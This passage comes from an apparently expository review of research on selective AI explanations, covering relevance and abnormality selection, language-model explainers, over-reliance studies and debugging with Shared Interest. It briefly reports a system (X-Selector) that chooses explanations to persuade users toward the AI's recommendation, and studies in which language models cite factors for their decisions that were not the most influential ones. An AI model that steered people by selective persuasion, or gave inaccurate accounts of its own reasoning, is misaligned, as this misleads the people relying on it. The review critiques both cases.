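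On the random reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%, both statistically significant differences. On the fixed reviews, they again produced no significant gain, and the trend was slightly negative. Because the panel's judgments were the same in both cases, the choice of reviews is probably a better explanation for the two experiments' different results than the change from personal to panel input. The random sample better represents reviews in general, but the positive result comes from two groups of about 40 people.

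The selection may have helped by raising the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer when the AI was wrong, from 35.9% to 43.5%. Most of the highlighted words still supported the wrong answer in those cases. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%.

Participants in the second experiment again felt that they understood the AI better with selective explanations, but they did not rate the AI as more useful or the task as more demanding. Lai and colleagues infer that giving input caused both of those effects in the first experiment. This is plausible, though it relies on comparing people from different experiments. If the inference is right, asking recipients for their own judgments could make a system more popular without improving their decisions.

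The experiments lack two comparisons that would show where the gain came from. First, no group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so selective explanations might only have undone some of the harm that the original ones caused. Second, the experiments didn't compare selective explanations with ones filtered by a standard list of common words. Many of the greyed-out words were common ones such as "this" and "is", which a list could have removed without asking anyone for a judgment, so this comparison would show how much the belief prediction model adds.

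#### How large the gain would be in ordinary use

The AI was wrong about half the reviews in the experiment, but it is wrong about only 14.8% of reviews overall. Lai and colleagues do not adjust their result for this difference, so the adjustment below is a separate calculation based on their published figures.

Overall agreement with the AI on the random reviews was 69.0% with the original explanations and 63.3% with selective ones. Since half the predictions were correct, overall agreement is the average of agreement with correct predictions and agreement with wrong ones. Agreement with correct predictions was therefore 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6% with the original explanations and 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1% with selective ones. For an AI that is correct a fraction *a* of the time, a person's expected accuracy is:

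accuracy = *a* × agreement with correct predictions + (1 − *a*) × (1 − over-reliance)

| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy with original explanations | Person's accuracy with selective explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (in the experiment) | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 points |
| 85.2% (on all test reviews) | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 points |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 points |

At the model's real accuracy, the gain shrinks from 7.2 points to about 3.2. About 1.9 of those 3.2 points come from lower over-reliance and 1.3 from slightly higher agreement with correct predictions. If the higher agreement was only chance, the gain would be closer to 1.9 points. A gain of 3.2 points is still worthwhile because it would remove about a quarter of people's remaining errors.

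The last row shows that if the AI were right 95% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the experiment would do worse, even with selective explanations, than if they accepted every prediction. The calculation assumes that their behaviour would stay the same, which may be wrong. People who rarely see an AI make a mistake might check its predictions less carefully, which would increase both over-reliance and agreement with correct predictions.

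### Giving a language model a theory to apply

The second method needs no judgments from recipients. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, used language models to explain predictions about whether students would pass an online course. The system works in four stages:

1. A neural network predicts whether a student will pass from 45 measures of behaviour over the first five weeks, such as how often the student logs in and how many problems they solve.
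2. One of three standard methods identifies the features behind the prediction. One of them is LIME, and the other two look for changes that would reverse the prediction.
3. A language model receives these features, the student's values and a description of the course. It also receives instructions based on a theory of explanation, and writes a report on the causes that it selects.
4. A second prompt has the language model turn the report into at most 200 words of feedback in the tone of a friendly professor, with two recommended actions for particular weeks of the course.

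Editing a few lines of text in the third stage changes the selectivity goal. The researchers wrote seven versions of this text based on theories, including one for relevance, one for abnormality, one for necessity and robustness, and two that contrast what happened with what did not. An eighth version, the baseline, contained only the instruction to think step by step. The researchers used three language models (GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B) to generate 21,915 explanations.

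These versions differ from the goals that Lai and colleagues defined, even where the names are the same. The relevance prompt is for the causes most relevant to the user, but also for information the student does not already have. The abnormality prompt requires a cause to be unusual, recent and within the student's control. This combines abnormality with changeability, so a good result could come from either, and no prompt tests changeability alone.

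#### Whether the language models follow the theory

The researchers checked the explanations with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text selected causes for their abnormality. GPT-4o answered most of these questions, after agreeing with human annotators about 95% of the time on a shared set. On average, more than 82% of the answers were "yes" for every combination of theory and attribution method.

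This shows that the language models usually organized their reports as instructed, but it is weaker evidence that they chose the right causes. None of the questions about abnormality checks whether a feature's value was unusual. The published prompt would also make it hard for the language model to judge this. It gives the student's values on a scale from 0, the lowest value for any student, to 1, the highest, but does not give the average. A student who scores 0.09 for number of sessions might be typical if a few others log in far more often.

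In the published examples, all three language models received the abnormality prompt for the same student, whom the neural network gave a 99.74% chance of passing. The student scored 0.09 for sessions in week five. Gemma's report described this as "significantly low" compared with an average that the prompt had not supplied, and GPT-4o's report also described unusually low engagement. Llama's report described unusually high engagement and a high number of sessions. At least one of these reports must be wrong. Low engagement is also an odd reason to predict that a student will almost certainly pass, so the first two reports read more like advice on what to improve than an explanation of the prediction.

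Adding averages to the prompt would be an easy improvement. The prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) includes a table of each feature's attribution, its value in this case and its average value. In the loan example, a table like this would show that the applicant has five credit enquiries and the average is one. But an average doesn't show how widely applicants vary, so a language model would also need to be told that only 2 in 100 have five or more.

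#### What students preferred

In the user study, 114 university students imagined taking three online courses and read explanations of predictions about their performance. They saw four explanations at a time, one from a standard method and three from the new system, and picked the one they liked best. They picked one of the new system's explanations 89.52% of the time.

Three of the four options came from the new system, so if that percentage counts these choices, a student who picked at random would have favoured it 75% of the time. The researchers still found a significant difference in preference. Students also rated the standard explanations lower on separate scales, with an average usefulness rating of 3.59 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for the contrastive ones.

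The comparison cannot show that choosing reasons by a theory caused the preference, because the explanations also differed in many other ways. The standard ones referred to "this student", gave the probability of passing, and listed and defined features with names such as "CompetencyAlignment". The new ones addressed the student directly, mentioned course topics and recommended what to do next. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found that people in another task significantly preferred explanations in ordinary language to maps of feature importance, so the format may account for much of the preference here.

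One of the six versions in the study was a baseline with no theory. Comparing the theories with each other is more informative than comparing them with this baseline, because the theory-based explanations shared a format. Swamy and colleagues found no significant differences between the theories in students' ratings, so there is little reason to think that the choice of theory mattered to students.

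#### Simulated improvements by theory

The researchers also estimated whether the explanations would lead students to take useful actions. Participants used the explanation they preferred to choose one of ten actions for the following week, such as attempting more problems. The researchers then raised the matching features in that week's data and used a neural network to predict the student's performance again.

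Predicted performance rose most with contrastive explanations, by an average of 28.2%, followed by necessity and robustness at 24.9%. The relevance and abnormality versions both did worse, even though the abnormality prompt specifies causes that students can control. The average gain was also higher with an attribution method that searches for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the prediction (20.7%) than with LIME (13.5%).

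These are weak grounds for ranking the theories. No student took any of the actions, and the neural network had learned which behaviours correlate with passing, not which ones cause it. Students who solve many problems may pass because they are able or motivated, in which case raising the number of problems solved in a simulation would exaggerate the benefit. The data came from only six students. Participants also chose which explanation to act on, so each theory's result may come from a different group of people. Swamy and colleagues call for a larger study.

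Swamy's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports the same experiment and is not a replication. It adds the finding that two neural networks with the same design, training data and accuracy could produce very different explanations for the same students because their training began from different random numbers. A system can only select from the reasons it receives, so if those reasons are unstable, its selection will also be unstable, whatever goal it uses.

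### Later tests and newer selectors

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Lai and colleagues' decision results. The closest large study of selectivity is *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 698 people in 2022. Each participant read about an AI decision in one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of it. Some explanations gave all the causes and others only a few.

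Overall, participants rated the complete explanation highest on every quality in the questionnaire, including usefulness and trust. In the loan scenario, however, they favoured both an explanation of what the applicant would have needed to get the loan and a comparison with somebody who had got one. The overall preference for complete explanations counts against the idea that people always want fewer reasons. It does not contradict the film-review experiments, because nobody in the survey had to decide whether an AI was right, and the short explanations followed fixed formats that were not learned from what people found relevant.

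Participants' comments offer some support for the relevance goal. About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by mentioning particular features, often ones they already believed were important, such as income for a loan. They did this less often for medical diagnoses, presumably because they had fewer beliefs about them. But people may like an explanation that confirms their beliefs whether or not the AI's prediction is correct, so their approval can't replace a test of over-reliance.

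#### Language models that put attributions into words

Many newer systems use a language model mainly to describe attributions in plain language. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a working system that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts first received charts of SHAP values, which took a long time to interpret. After the developers added written summaries, analysts reported needing less time to form a first view of an alert. The summaries replaced coded feature names with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows", so the benefit may come more from the wording than from the selection of reasons.

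A fluent summary can still leave out something important. *NEURON* (2026) tested this for explanations of clinical predictions by measuring how much of the total SHAP weight came from the features mentioned in each text, and found an average of 94.2%. On a scale of how easily people could make sense of an explanation, the texts scored 0.79 and the raw SHAP output 0.27. The texts were easier to understand and omitted very little, but this also means that the system did little selecting.

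A short list omits more in the case of the refused loan. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the six contributions add up to 3.05. An explanation that named only the debt-to-income ratio, income and credit enquiries would cover 1.90 of that, or 62%. This percentage doesn't show whether the omitted reasons matter to the applicant, but a designer could use it to detect when a selectivity goal is discarding most of what drove the prediction.

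*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses one language model to draft the text and then revise it in response to separate feedback on faithfulness and coherence. This could catch an error like Llama's "high" number of sessions, if the feedback is reliable.

#### Language models that choose the reasons themselves

Other systems choose reasons without using attributions. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a language model receives a summary of a customer's behaviour and picks reasons to expect a repeat purchase, without seeing attribution values or the internals of the model that ranks the products. The researchers then use SHAP and a similar method to test whether the features it chose matter to different kinds of predictive model. They do not present its choices as a replacement for attributions.

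Such a test is necessary even if the language model made the decision itself. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the top three factors that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models cited for their own decisions with the measured influence of those factors. When the models recommended advisors, the frequently cited factors were mostly the influential ones. When they monitored prompts for risks, the category they cited most often was not the one with the strongest effect. The paper advises treating such explanations as claims to test. A selector therefore needs more than a better language model, because a list of three plausible reasons can omit a more influential one.

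#### Explicit rules and explicit aims

A designer can balance several goals with a formula instead of leaving the balance to a language model. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a rule-based system for smart environments, such as automated homes, that chooses among counterfactual explanations. It first discards most changes the user could not make. It then scores the rest on four properties: how few changes they involve, how recent the events are, how close the alternative is to what happened, and how abnormal the events are. Finally, it combines the scores with a standard formula and picks the best candidate.

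The system has to treat abnormality differently depending on whether a change removes or adds something. Removing an unusual event is a good suggestion, so the event's abnormality raises the suggestion's score. Suggested additions score higher if they would lead to a normal state. Swamy and colleagues' abnormality prompt combines similar factors, but explicit scores let a developer see why one explanation ranked above another and adjust how much each factor counts.

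A system can also select explanations to guide a user's decision rather than to help them understand a prediction. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes X-Selector, which predicts how different sets of explanations would affect a user's decision. It then shows the set that should bring that decision closest to the one the AI recommends. In a trading task, people generally did better with X-Selector than when they saw every explanation.

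Like the belief prediction model, X-Selector learns from people's responses, but it predicts what will persuade them instead of what they consider relevant. This helps users when the AI's recommendation is good and harms them when it is bad. The results differed between a more accurate and a less accurate AI, which the researchers suggest may mean that participants judged the AI's reliability for themselves. They propose weakening the guidance when the AI is less accurate. The system would then need a reliable estimate of whether its recommendation is correct, and over-reliance is most dangerous when it lacks one.

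## Selecting for relevance to the user's task

Lai and colleagues tested only one of the three selectivity goals, relevance, on people. "Relevant" has at least four meanings in research on explanation, and a system can show quite different reasons depending on which one its designer has in mind.

### Four meanings of "relevant"

In the film-review system, a reason is relevant if it agrees with the reader's own reasoning. A word stays highlighted if the reader would also have used it to judge the review.

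A reason can also be relevant because it fills a gap in what the recipient knows. Hilton's conversational model uses "relevant" in this sense, because someone who answers a question should tell the questioner something new. Miller describes a similar proposal by the AI researcher David Leake, who argued that an explanation should show why a surprising event was reasonable and help identify the faulty reasoning that made it surprising.

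For Bob and his thatched roof, a reason was relevant if it mattered to his decision. A reason can also be relevant because it helps answer a specific question, such as whether a model is biased against a protected group. Lai and colleagues say that an auditor asking this question needs to see features such as race and gender, along with features that correlate with them, such as zip codes.

A feature can be relevant to the task and still be evidence of bias. The survey in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) let participants who had disagreed with an AI about applicants say separately that its explanations included irrelevant features or that its decisions were unfair to applicants of different genders. Auditors may disagree about which features matter. In *Explaining Models* (2019), participants often judged an algorithm's fairness by the features it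 used, but they differed over whether using race was fair.

The table applies the four meanings to the refused loan application.

| Meaning of "relevant" | Recipient | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the recipient's reasoning | An officer who judges applicants by income, debt, credit history and late payments | Those four features |
| Fills a gap in the recipient's knowledge | The same officer, after reading those four figures in the application | Credit enquiries and the outdated browser |
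| Bears on the decision at hand | An officer with time to verify one figure | Debt-to-income ratio, which contributes most |
| Bears on a set question | An auditor looking for age bias | Years of credit history, because young applicants cannot have many |

Agreement and gap-filling select opposite reasons here, with each of the six features selected by only one of them. Lai and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating surprising reasons as a separate goal, abnormality. Swamy and colleagues asked for both kinds of reason in their relevance prompt, leaving the language model to resolve the conflict.

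If the goal is agreement, the officer sees debt (+0.70), income (+0.60), credit history (+0.40) and late payments (−0.30). Together they raise the average score of −1.00 by 1.40 to 0.40, which is a 60% chance of refusal. The lender would therefore have refused this applicant even without the enquiries and the browser.

### Why relevance might reduce over-reliance

Lai and colleagues suggest that playing down irrelevant reasons helped people notice the AI's mistakes. As a general argument for relevance, in the sense of agreement, this needs four premises:

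1. Users know which reasons should matter.
2. When a model is wrong, its prediction rests more on reasons that should not matter.
3. Playing down those reasons makes the mistake easier to see.
4. Users read the explanation.

### Do users know what should matter?

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a mathematical reason why users' knowledge is so important. Let f(x) be the true answer for a case x and g(x) the model's prediction. The model's error is then:

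z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction is trying to estimate the model's error, z(x). Methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from the model g alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once people have seen the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their estimate of the true answer or the error unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The proof relies on the explanation being statistically independent of the true answer, given the case and the model. It also assumes that the prediction is already the model's best guess.

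They illustrate this with an alien who cannot understand human language. The alien learns that a model sorted an article into the sports category because it contained the word "basketball". This helps the alien predict how the model will sort other articles, but it doesn't help the alien judge whether the original article is really about sport.

A selective explanation, by contrast, adds human judgments about the task, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could help even a recipient who knows nothing, if the people who supplied the judgments knew something. For film reviews they probably did, since most readers can tell that "waste" matters more than "this".

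People's knowledge is less dependable elsewhere. In an experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants used only a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers expected people to believe that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, but only 70 of the 136 participants who saw the features' names held these beliefs. Another 106 participants saw the same information labelled "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the names, which suggests that people defer to a model when they have nothing to check it against.

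Users can also be wrong about what matters. In hotel reviews that Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss, the word "Chicago" was a useful sign that a review was fake. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to give specific details such as the street. Most readers would not expect a city's name to matter, so a system selecting for relevance would probably grey out "Chicago" even though it helps the model detect fake reviews.

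### Do wrong predictions rest on worse reasons?

The film-review experiment offers some support for this premise. Greying out irrelevant words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer, mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the greyed-out words must have supported the wrong answer more often than the words that stayed highlighted.

The balance between reasons for and against a prediction can also be a warning sign. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 participants to think aloud as they guessed people's incomes from census records or professions from online biographies. Participants made each guess alone first and later with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For half of the later guesses, the explanation consisted of LIME attributions.

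The researchers identified the explanations in which the attributions for and against nearly cancelled out. By a tally of their published counts, this happened for 41 of the 78 wrong predictions that participants saw with attributions (53%) and 23 of the 130 right ones (18%). Few participants noticed the pattern. Greying out irrelevant words might make it easier to spot, because doing so brought the two colours closer to an even split on wrong predictions in the film-review experiment.

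But a model can also make mistakes when all its reasons are relevant. If a lender's model gave too much weight to debt, it could refuse a reliable borrower for reasons a loan officer would accept. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model may also use patterns that have little to do with human knowledge, such as textures in images. Its reasons may then look odd even when its prediction is correct.

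### Does playing down bad reasons expose the mistake?

The answer depends partly on whether the display hides the irrelevant reasons or greys them out. Suppose the loan applicant earned the average income of $50,000 instead of $38,000. The total score would fall to 0.85, which still means a 70% chance of refusal. But the officer's four features would produce a score of −0.20, and the lender would have accepted the application on those features alone.

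The same selection can expose a mistake or conceal it, depending on how the display treats the less relevant factors. If it greys out the enquiries and the browser but still shows the size of their contributions, the officer can see that the refusal depends on them. If it hides them, she sees only high debt and a short credit history, which are both sensible reasons to refuse a loan.

Chen, Feng and colleagues measured how much showing people a bad reason for a prediction affects whether they agree with it. Because their model was artificial, they could change which feature the explanation highlighted while keeping the prediction the same. Some profiles, for example, described people in their twenties with master's degrees, whom the model predicted would earn more than $50,000. The 70 participants with the expected beliefs agreed with such predictions 90.7% of the time when the explanation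 highlighted education, and 83.6% of the time when it highlighted age, which they saw as less important and as evidence against the prediction.

Bad reasons therefore made people somewhat more suspicious, and a display that hid those reasons would lose this effect. But the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the suspicion was useful.

Suspicion can also cause mistakes. In 6 of 95 cases in the think-aloud study, participants who saw attributions abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it. They did so mainly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. Playing down minor oddities might prevent some of these mistakes.

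### Do users read explanations?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants barely read the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, and could then change their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

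This was a harsh test, because the case was the easiest in the study and the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer. But the same pattern appeared throughout the study. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because people are likely to read least closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake. In the think-aloud study, attributions led participants to the right answer in only 3 of the 47 cases where they and the AI had both been wrong. Showing participants two similar people from the training data, with their true incomes or professions, did so in 10 of 40 such cases.

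This fits the theorem, because the true answers are information from outside the model. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests another use for relevance. Lai and colleagues propose choosing similar cases by giving more weight to features the recipient considers relevant.

People look more closely when the AI disagrees with them, but this doesn't always help them judge whether it is right. Spillner and colleagues found that participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Written explanations held their attention longest, but people with no experience of AI who read them switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Highlighting, the format most like the film-review display, had no significant effect on how often people switched.

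Relevance might still help people who only glance at an explanation. One participant in the think-aloud study said that the highlighting led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Greying out irrelevant words changes the balance of colours they see. Such users would only need to notice the colours to benefit, but reaching the right answer this way would show less about their understanding. They would have benefited from the relevance judgments behind the display without necessarily finding anything wrong with the model's reasoning.

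### The objection that agreeable reasons are too persuasive

Critics of plausible explanations would expect selecting for relevance to increase over-reliance. If a system shows people reasons they already agree with, a wrong prediction may look sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. That belief may be false if the designer mistook a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

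*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. People want an explanation to help them understand how a model made a decision, not to persuade them that the decision is correct, even when it is. A designer who aims for plausibility has a different goal from theirs.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to search for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, could make the problem worse. *What's the Difference?* (2026) applies the idea to people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms. If the AI agrees with their first guess, they may become more confident in it even though other diagnoses remain plausible. Selecting reasons they already accept could increase that confidence further.

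Several studies support parts of this objection:

- In the think-aloud study, participants who saw attributions gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 18 cases. In six of these, they found the explanation agreeable. In eight they admitted to having little idea of the answer, and in four they followed the AI despite disagreeing with its explanation.
- Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed in a study with domain experts that misleading explanations can win people's trust in a problematic model. They designed these explanations to mislead, however, which is different from selecting real reasons.
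- *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

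Other evidence suggests that people may be less influenced by the parts of an explanation they agree with than critics fear. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested whether explanations with conflicting parts reinforced people's first opinions, since readers could focus on the part they liked. The researchers found no strong evidence of this beyond a general tendency to stick with first decisions, whatever the explanation.

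*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence without judging its content. If that is typical, selecting agreeable reasons would do little good and little extra harm.

Defenders of relevance can argue that plausibility is useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as desirable because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. More importantly, over-reliance fell in the film-review experiment with randomly drawn reviews, although the objection predicts a rise. This is the most direct evidence available, but most people know what should matter in that task, and the display greyed out irrelevant words without hiding them.

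The objection is therefore much stronger for systems that hide irrelevant reasons, and for tasks that users understand poorly. Lai and colleagues themselves see a possible tension, because people seldom explain their reasoning to help others find flaws in it. An experiment comparing hiding with greying out would be a good way to test how serious the problem is.

### Choosing features that people understand

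People cannot use a reason to judge a prediction if they do not know what the reason means. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lender who refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. They propose solving this problem before training the model, by choosing features that people understand, so that the explanation has no obscure features to leave out.

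*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) reports a user study on choosing features that people understand. One dataset was used to predict whether telecoms customers would change provider, and the other to predict whether people smoked, based on physical measurements. Participants first rated how well they understood each feature. For each dataset, the researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features and trained a model on the five that people understood best. A comparison model used the five most informative features. In the smoking model, choosing understandable features replaced two blood measurements with age and weight.

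The researchers then turned SHAP attributions from both models into short written explanations. They showed 60 participants pairs of explanations and asked which one they understood better. Participants had an estimated 64.5% chance of choosing the explanation with understandable features for the telecoms data and 71.6% for the smoking data. Another 59 participants rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Those with understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher for telecoms and 0.08 points higher for smoking, and neither difference was significant. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the explanations they preferred any better.

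Choosing understandable features instead of the five most informative ones made almost no difference to accuracy, but using only five features may have reduced it. On the smoking data, both five-feature models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy for smokers and for non-smokers) of about 75.5%, while a model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%.

People can understand a feature without considering it relevant. The questionnaire covers both what a feature means and how it relates to the outcome, but Rossberg and colleagues average the answers into a single score. The outdated browser in the loan example might score well because it is easy to understand, even if most loan officers saw no reason for it to affect the decision.

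## Selecting for abnormality to find a model's errors

For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest selecting for abnormality, which means highlighting features that the engineer did not expect the model to use. For example, an engineer needs to know if the model treats the word "this" as a sign of a bad film review, even though greying out the word can help someone who is judging the review. Their experiments covered only relevance, so the evidence on abnormality comes mostly from research on whether explanations can reveal a model's errors at all.

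### Three meanings of "abnormal"

A feature can be abnormal because its value is rare, its value breaks a norm, or the model should not have relied on it. In the refused loan application, the five credit enquiries are a rare value. The 45% debt-to-income ratio would break a norm if the lender had a rule against lending to anyone above 40%. The outdated browser is the feature the model most likely should not have relied on, since it has no obvious bearing on whether someone will repay a loan.

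Psychological research on abnormal causes concerns rare events, such as Ralph's trip in Hilton and Slugoski's experiment, and broken norms, such as the professor taking a pen. Because rarity and rule-breaking are properties of the event rather than the model, looking for unusual applicants is a poor way to find where the model relies on something unexpected.

Fewer applicants have five or more enquiries than use an outdated browser, so a system that selected the rarest value would show the enquiries. Most engineers would accept those as a sensible reason for caution. They would rather see the browser, and would want to see it just as much if nine in ten applicants used an outdated one.

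### Why attributions favour unusual values

Many attribution methods compare each feature with its average value, so they already give unusual values more prominence. The applicant's outdated browser adds 0.45 to the refusal score. For the nine in ten applicants with a current browser, the same weight contributes only 0.50 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05. The model uses the browser to score everyone, but an engineer who checked a few typical applications would probably find the browser near the bottom of each list.

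Some methods for neural networks work in a similar way. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, describe one called integrated gradients, which starts from a baseline input:

attribution = (feature's value − baseline value) × average slope of the model's output between the two

A variant averages over baselines from the training data. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's weight, so this variant gives the same contributions as the loan table. A large attribution can come from a steep slope or an unusual value, and neither depends on what the engineer expects. The browser (+0.45) and the short credit history (+0.40) have similar attributions, but only the browser looks like a mistake.

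In image classifiers, attributions may be an even poorer guide to reliance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. The second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first version learned to use the clue. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

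The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test photographs with and without the watermark. The watermarked area typically received about twice the average attribution, whichever version of the training data the model had used. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or evenly spread in training explained at most 3%. Attributions to the watermark were highest in models trained without watermarks.

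An abnormality selector that used these attributions would flag a watermark the model had never learned to use. The researchers say the cause is the watermark's brightness and other eye-catching properties, which may matter less in text or lending records. But the experiment shows that when a highlight is surprising, an engineer still needs evidence that the model relies on the highlighted feature.

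### Reversing the belief prediction model

Attributions lack the engineer's expectations, which a belief prediction model can supply. Lai and colleagues note that in some uses abnormality is the reverse of relevance, which suggests running the same model backwards. They give no formula for this, but if *p* is the predicted probability that the engineer would consider a feature relevant, a simple one would be:

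unexpected reliance = size of the attribution × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the *p* values from an engineer's judgments were 0.05 for the browser, 0.80 for the credit enquiries, and at least 0.90 for the other four loan features. The browser would score 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 and the enquiries 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. None of the others would score more than 0.07.

In the film-review system, an explanation for an engineer would include the greyed-out words "this", "to" and "movie". A strong attribution to one of them suggests that the model learned a coincidental pattern in its 200 training reviews.

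The reversal would also produce false alarms about words that a sentiment model should use, such as the greyed-out "not" and "bad". The belief prediction model learned from words that people had not chosen, and not choosing a word is different from objecting to it. The reversed model would also miss some errors. If the film-review model treated "waste" as praise, the word would still count as relevant, and only its colour would show the mistake.

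Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the full explanation and highlighting the selected features when faithfulness is critical, as in debugging. An engineer could then see "waste" in the wrong colour even if the selector had missed it.

Some evidence suggests that an unsatisfying explanation can help people by making them more cautious. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were worse at spotting a language model's wrong answers when its explanations were more convincing. They trusted an answer less when they did not find its explanation helpful, and this caution was useful because most of those answers were wrong. However, this is only a correlation, and people may have found an explanation unhelpful because they had already noticed a mistake.

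### Sorting cases with Shared Interest

An engineer with thousands of predictions also needs to know which ones to inspect. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, sort cases by comparing the set of features that mattered most to the model (S) with the set that a person marked as important (G). They calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

- **IoU coverage** = features in both sets / features in either set
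- **Ground truth coverage** = features in both sets / features in G
- **Saliency coverage** = features in both sets / features in S

For the loan, let S be the five features that pushed towards refusal, and let G be the loan officer's four features: income, debt, credit history and late payments. The sets share three of six distinct features, so IoU coverage is 0.50. Ground truth coverage is 3/4 = 0.75, because late payments did not push towards refusal. Saliency coverage is 3/5 = 0.60, because the model also used the enquiries and the browser.

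The result depends on which contributions the engineer includes in S. If S includes only the three largest, saliency coverage rises to 0.67 and the browser is no longer in the comparison.

Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the prediction was right, which gives eight patterns:

| Overlap between model and person | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU coverage | Human aligned | Confuser |
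| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU coverage | Sufficient context | Distractor |

"Sufficient context" cases are especially useful for debugging because the model's predictions are correct, so an accuracy test would not flag them. In one example, a model correctly recognised a snowmobile, but mainly from the rider's helmet, so it could fail on a snowmobile without a rider.

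In a 30-minute session, a dermatologist used the method to examine a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing cases where it relied on the lesion itself. But the sorted cases also showed that it relied on surrounding skin and on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's harmless images. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were, concluded, "I would discard the model." Random browsing might have turned up one or two of these cases without showing how common they were.

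Low overlap can also mean that the human annotation was wrong. A researcher who used the method on beer reviews found several with incomplete or incorrect annotations, a problem the researcher had not noticed in an earlier manual analysis. These were single sessions with one expert each, so they show what the method can find but not how reliably.

High overlap does not prove that a model is sound, particularly if its developers trained it to achieve high overlap. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained models to recognise clothing in images that also contained a misleading clue, such as a coloured square. Some training methods rewarded the model for attributions that fell on the clothing. These methods raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that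 changed the training images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The best of them showed the model only the clothing, which worked well when the clue was separate from the clothing. Shared Interest is therefore more useful for choosing which predictions to inspect than for certifying that a model has no errors.

### Errors that nobody has imagined

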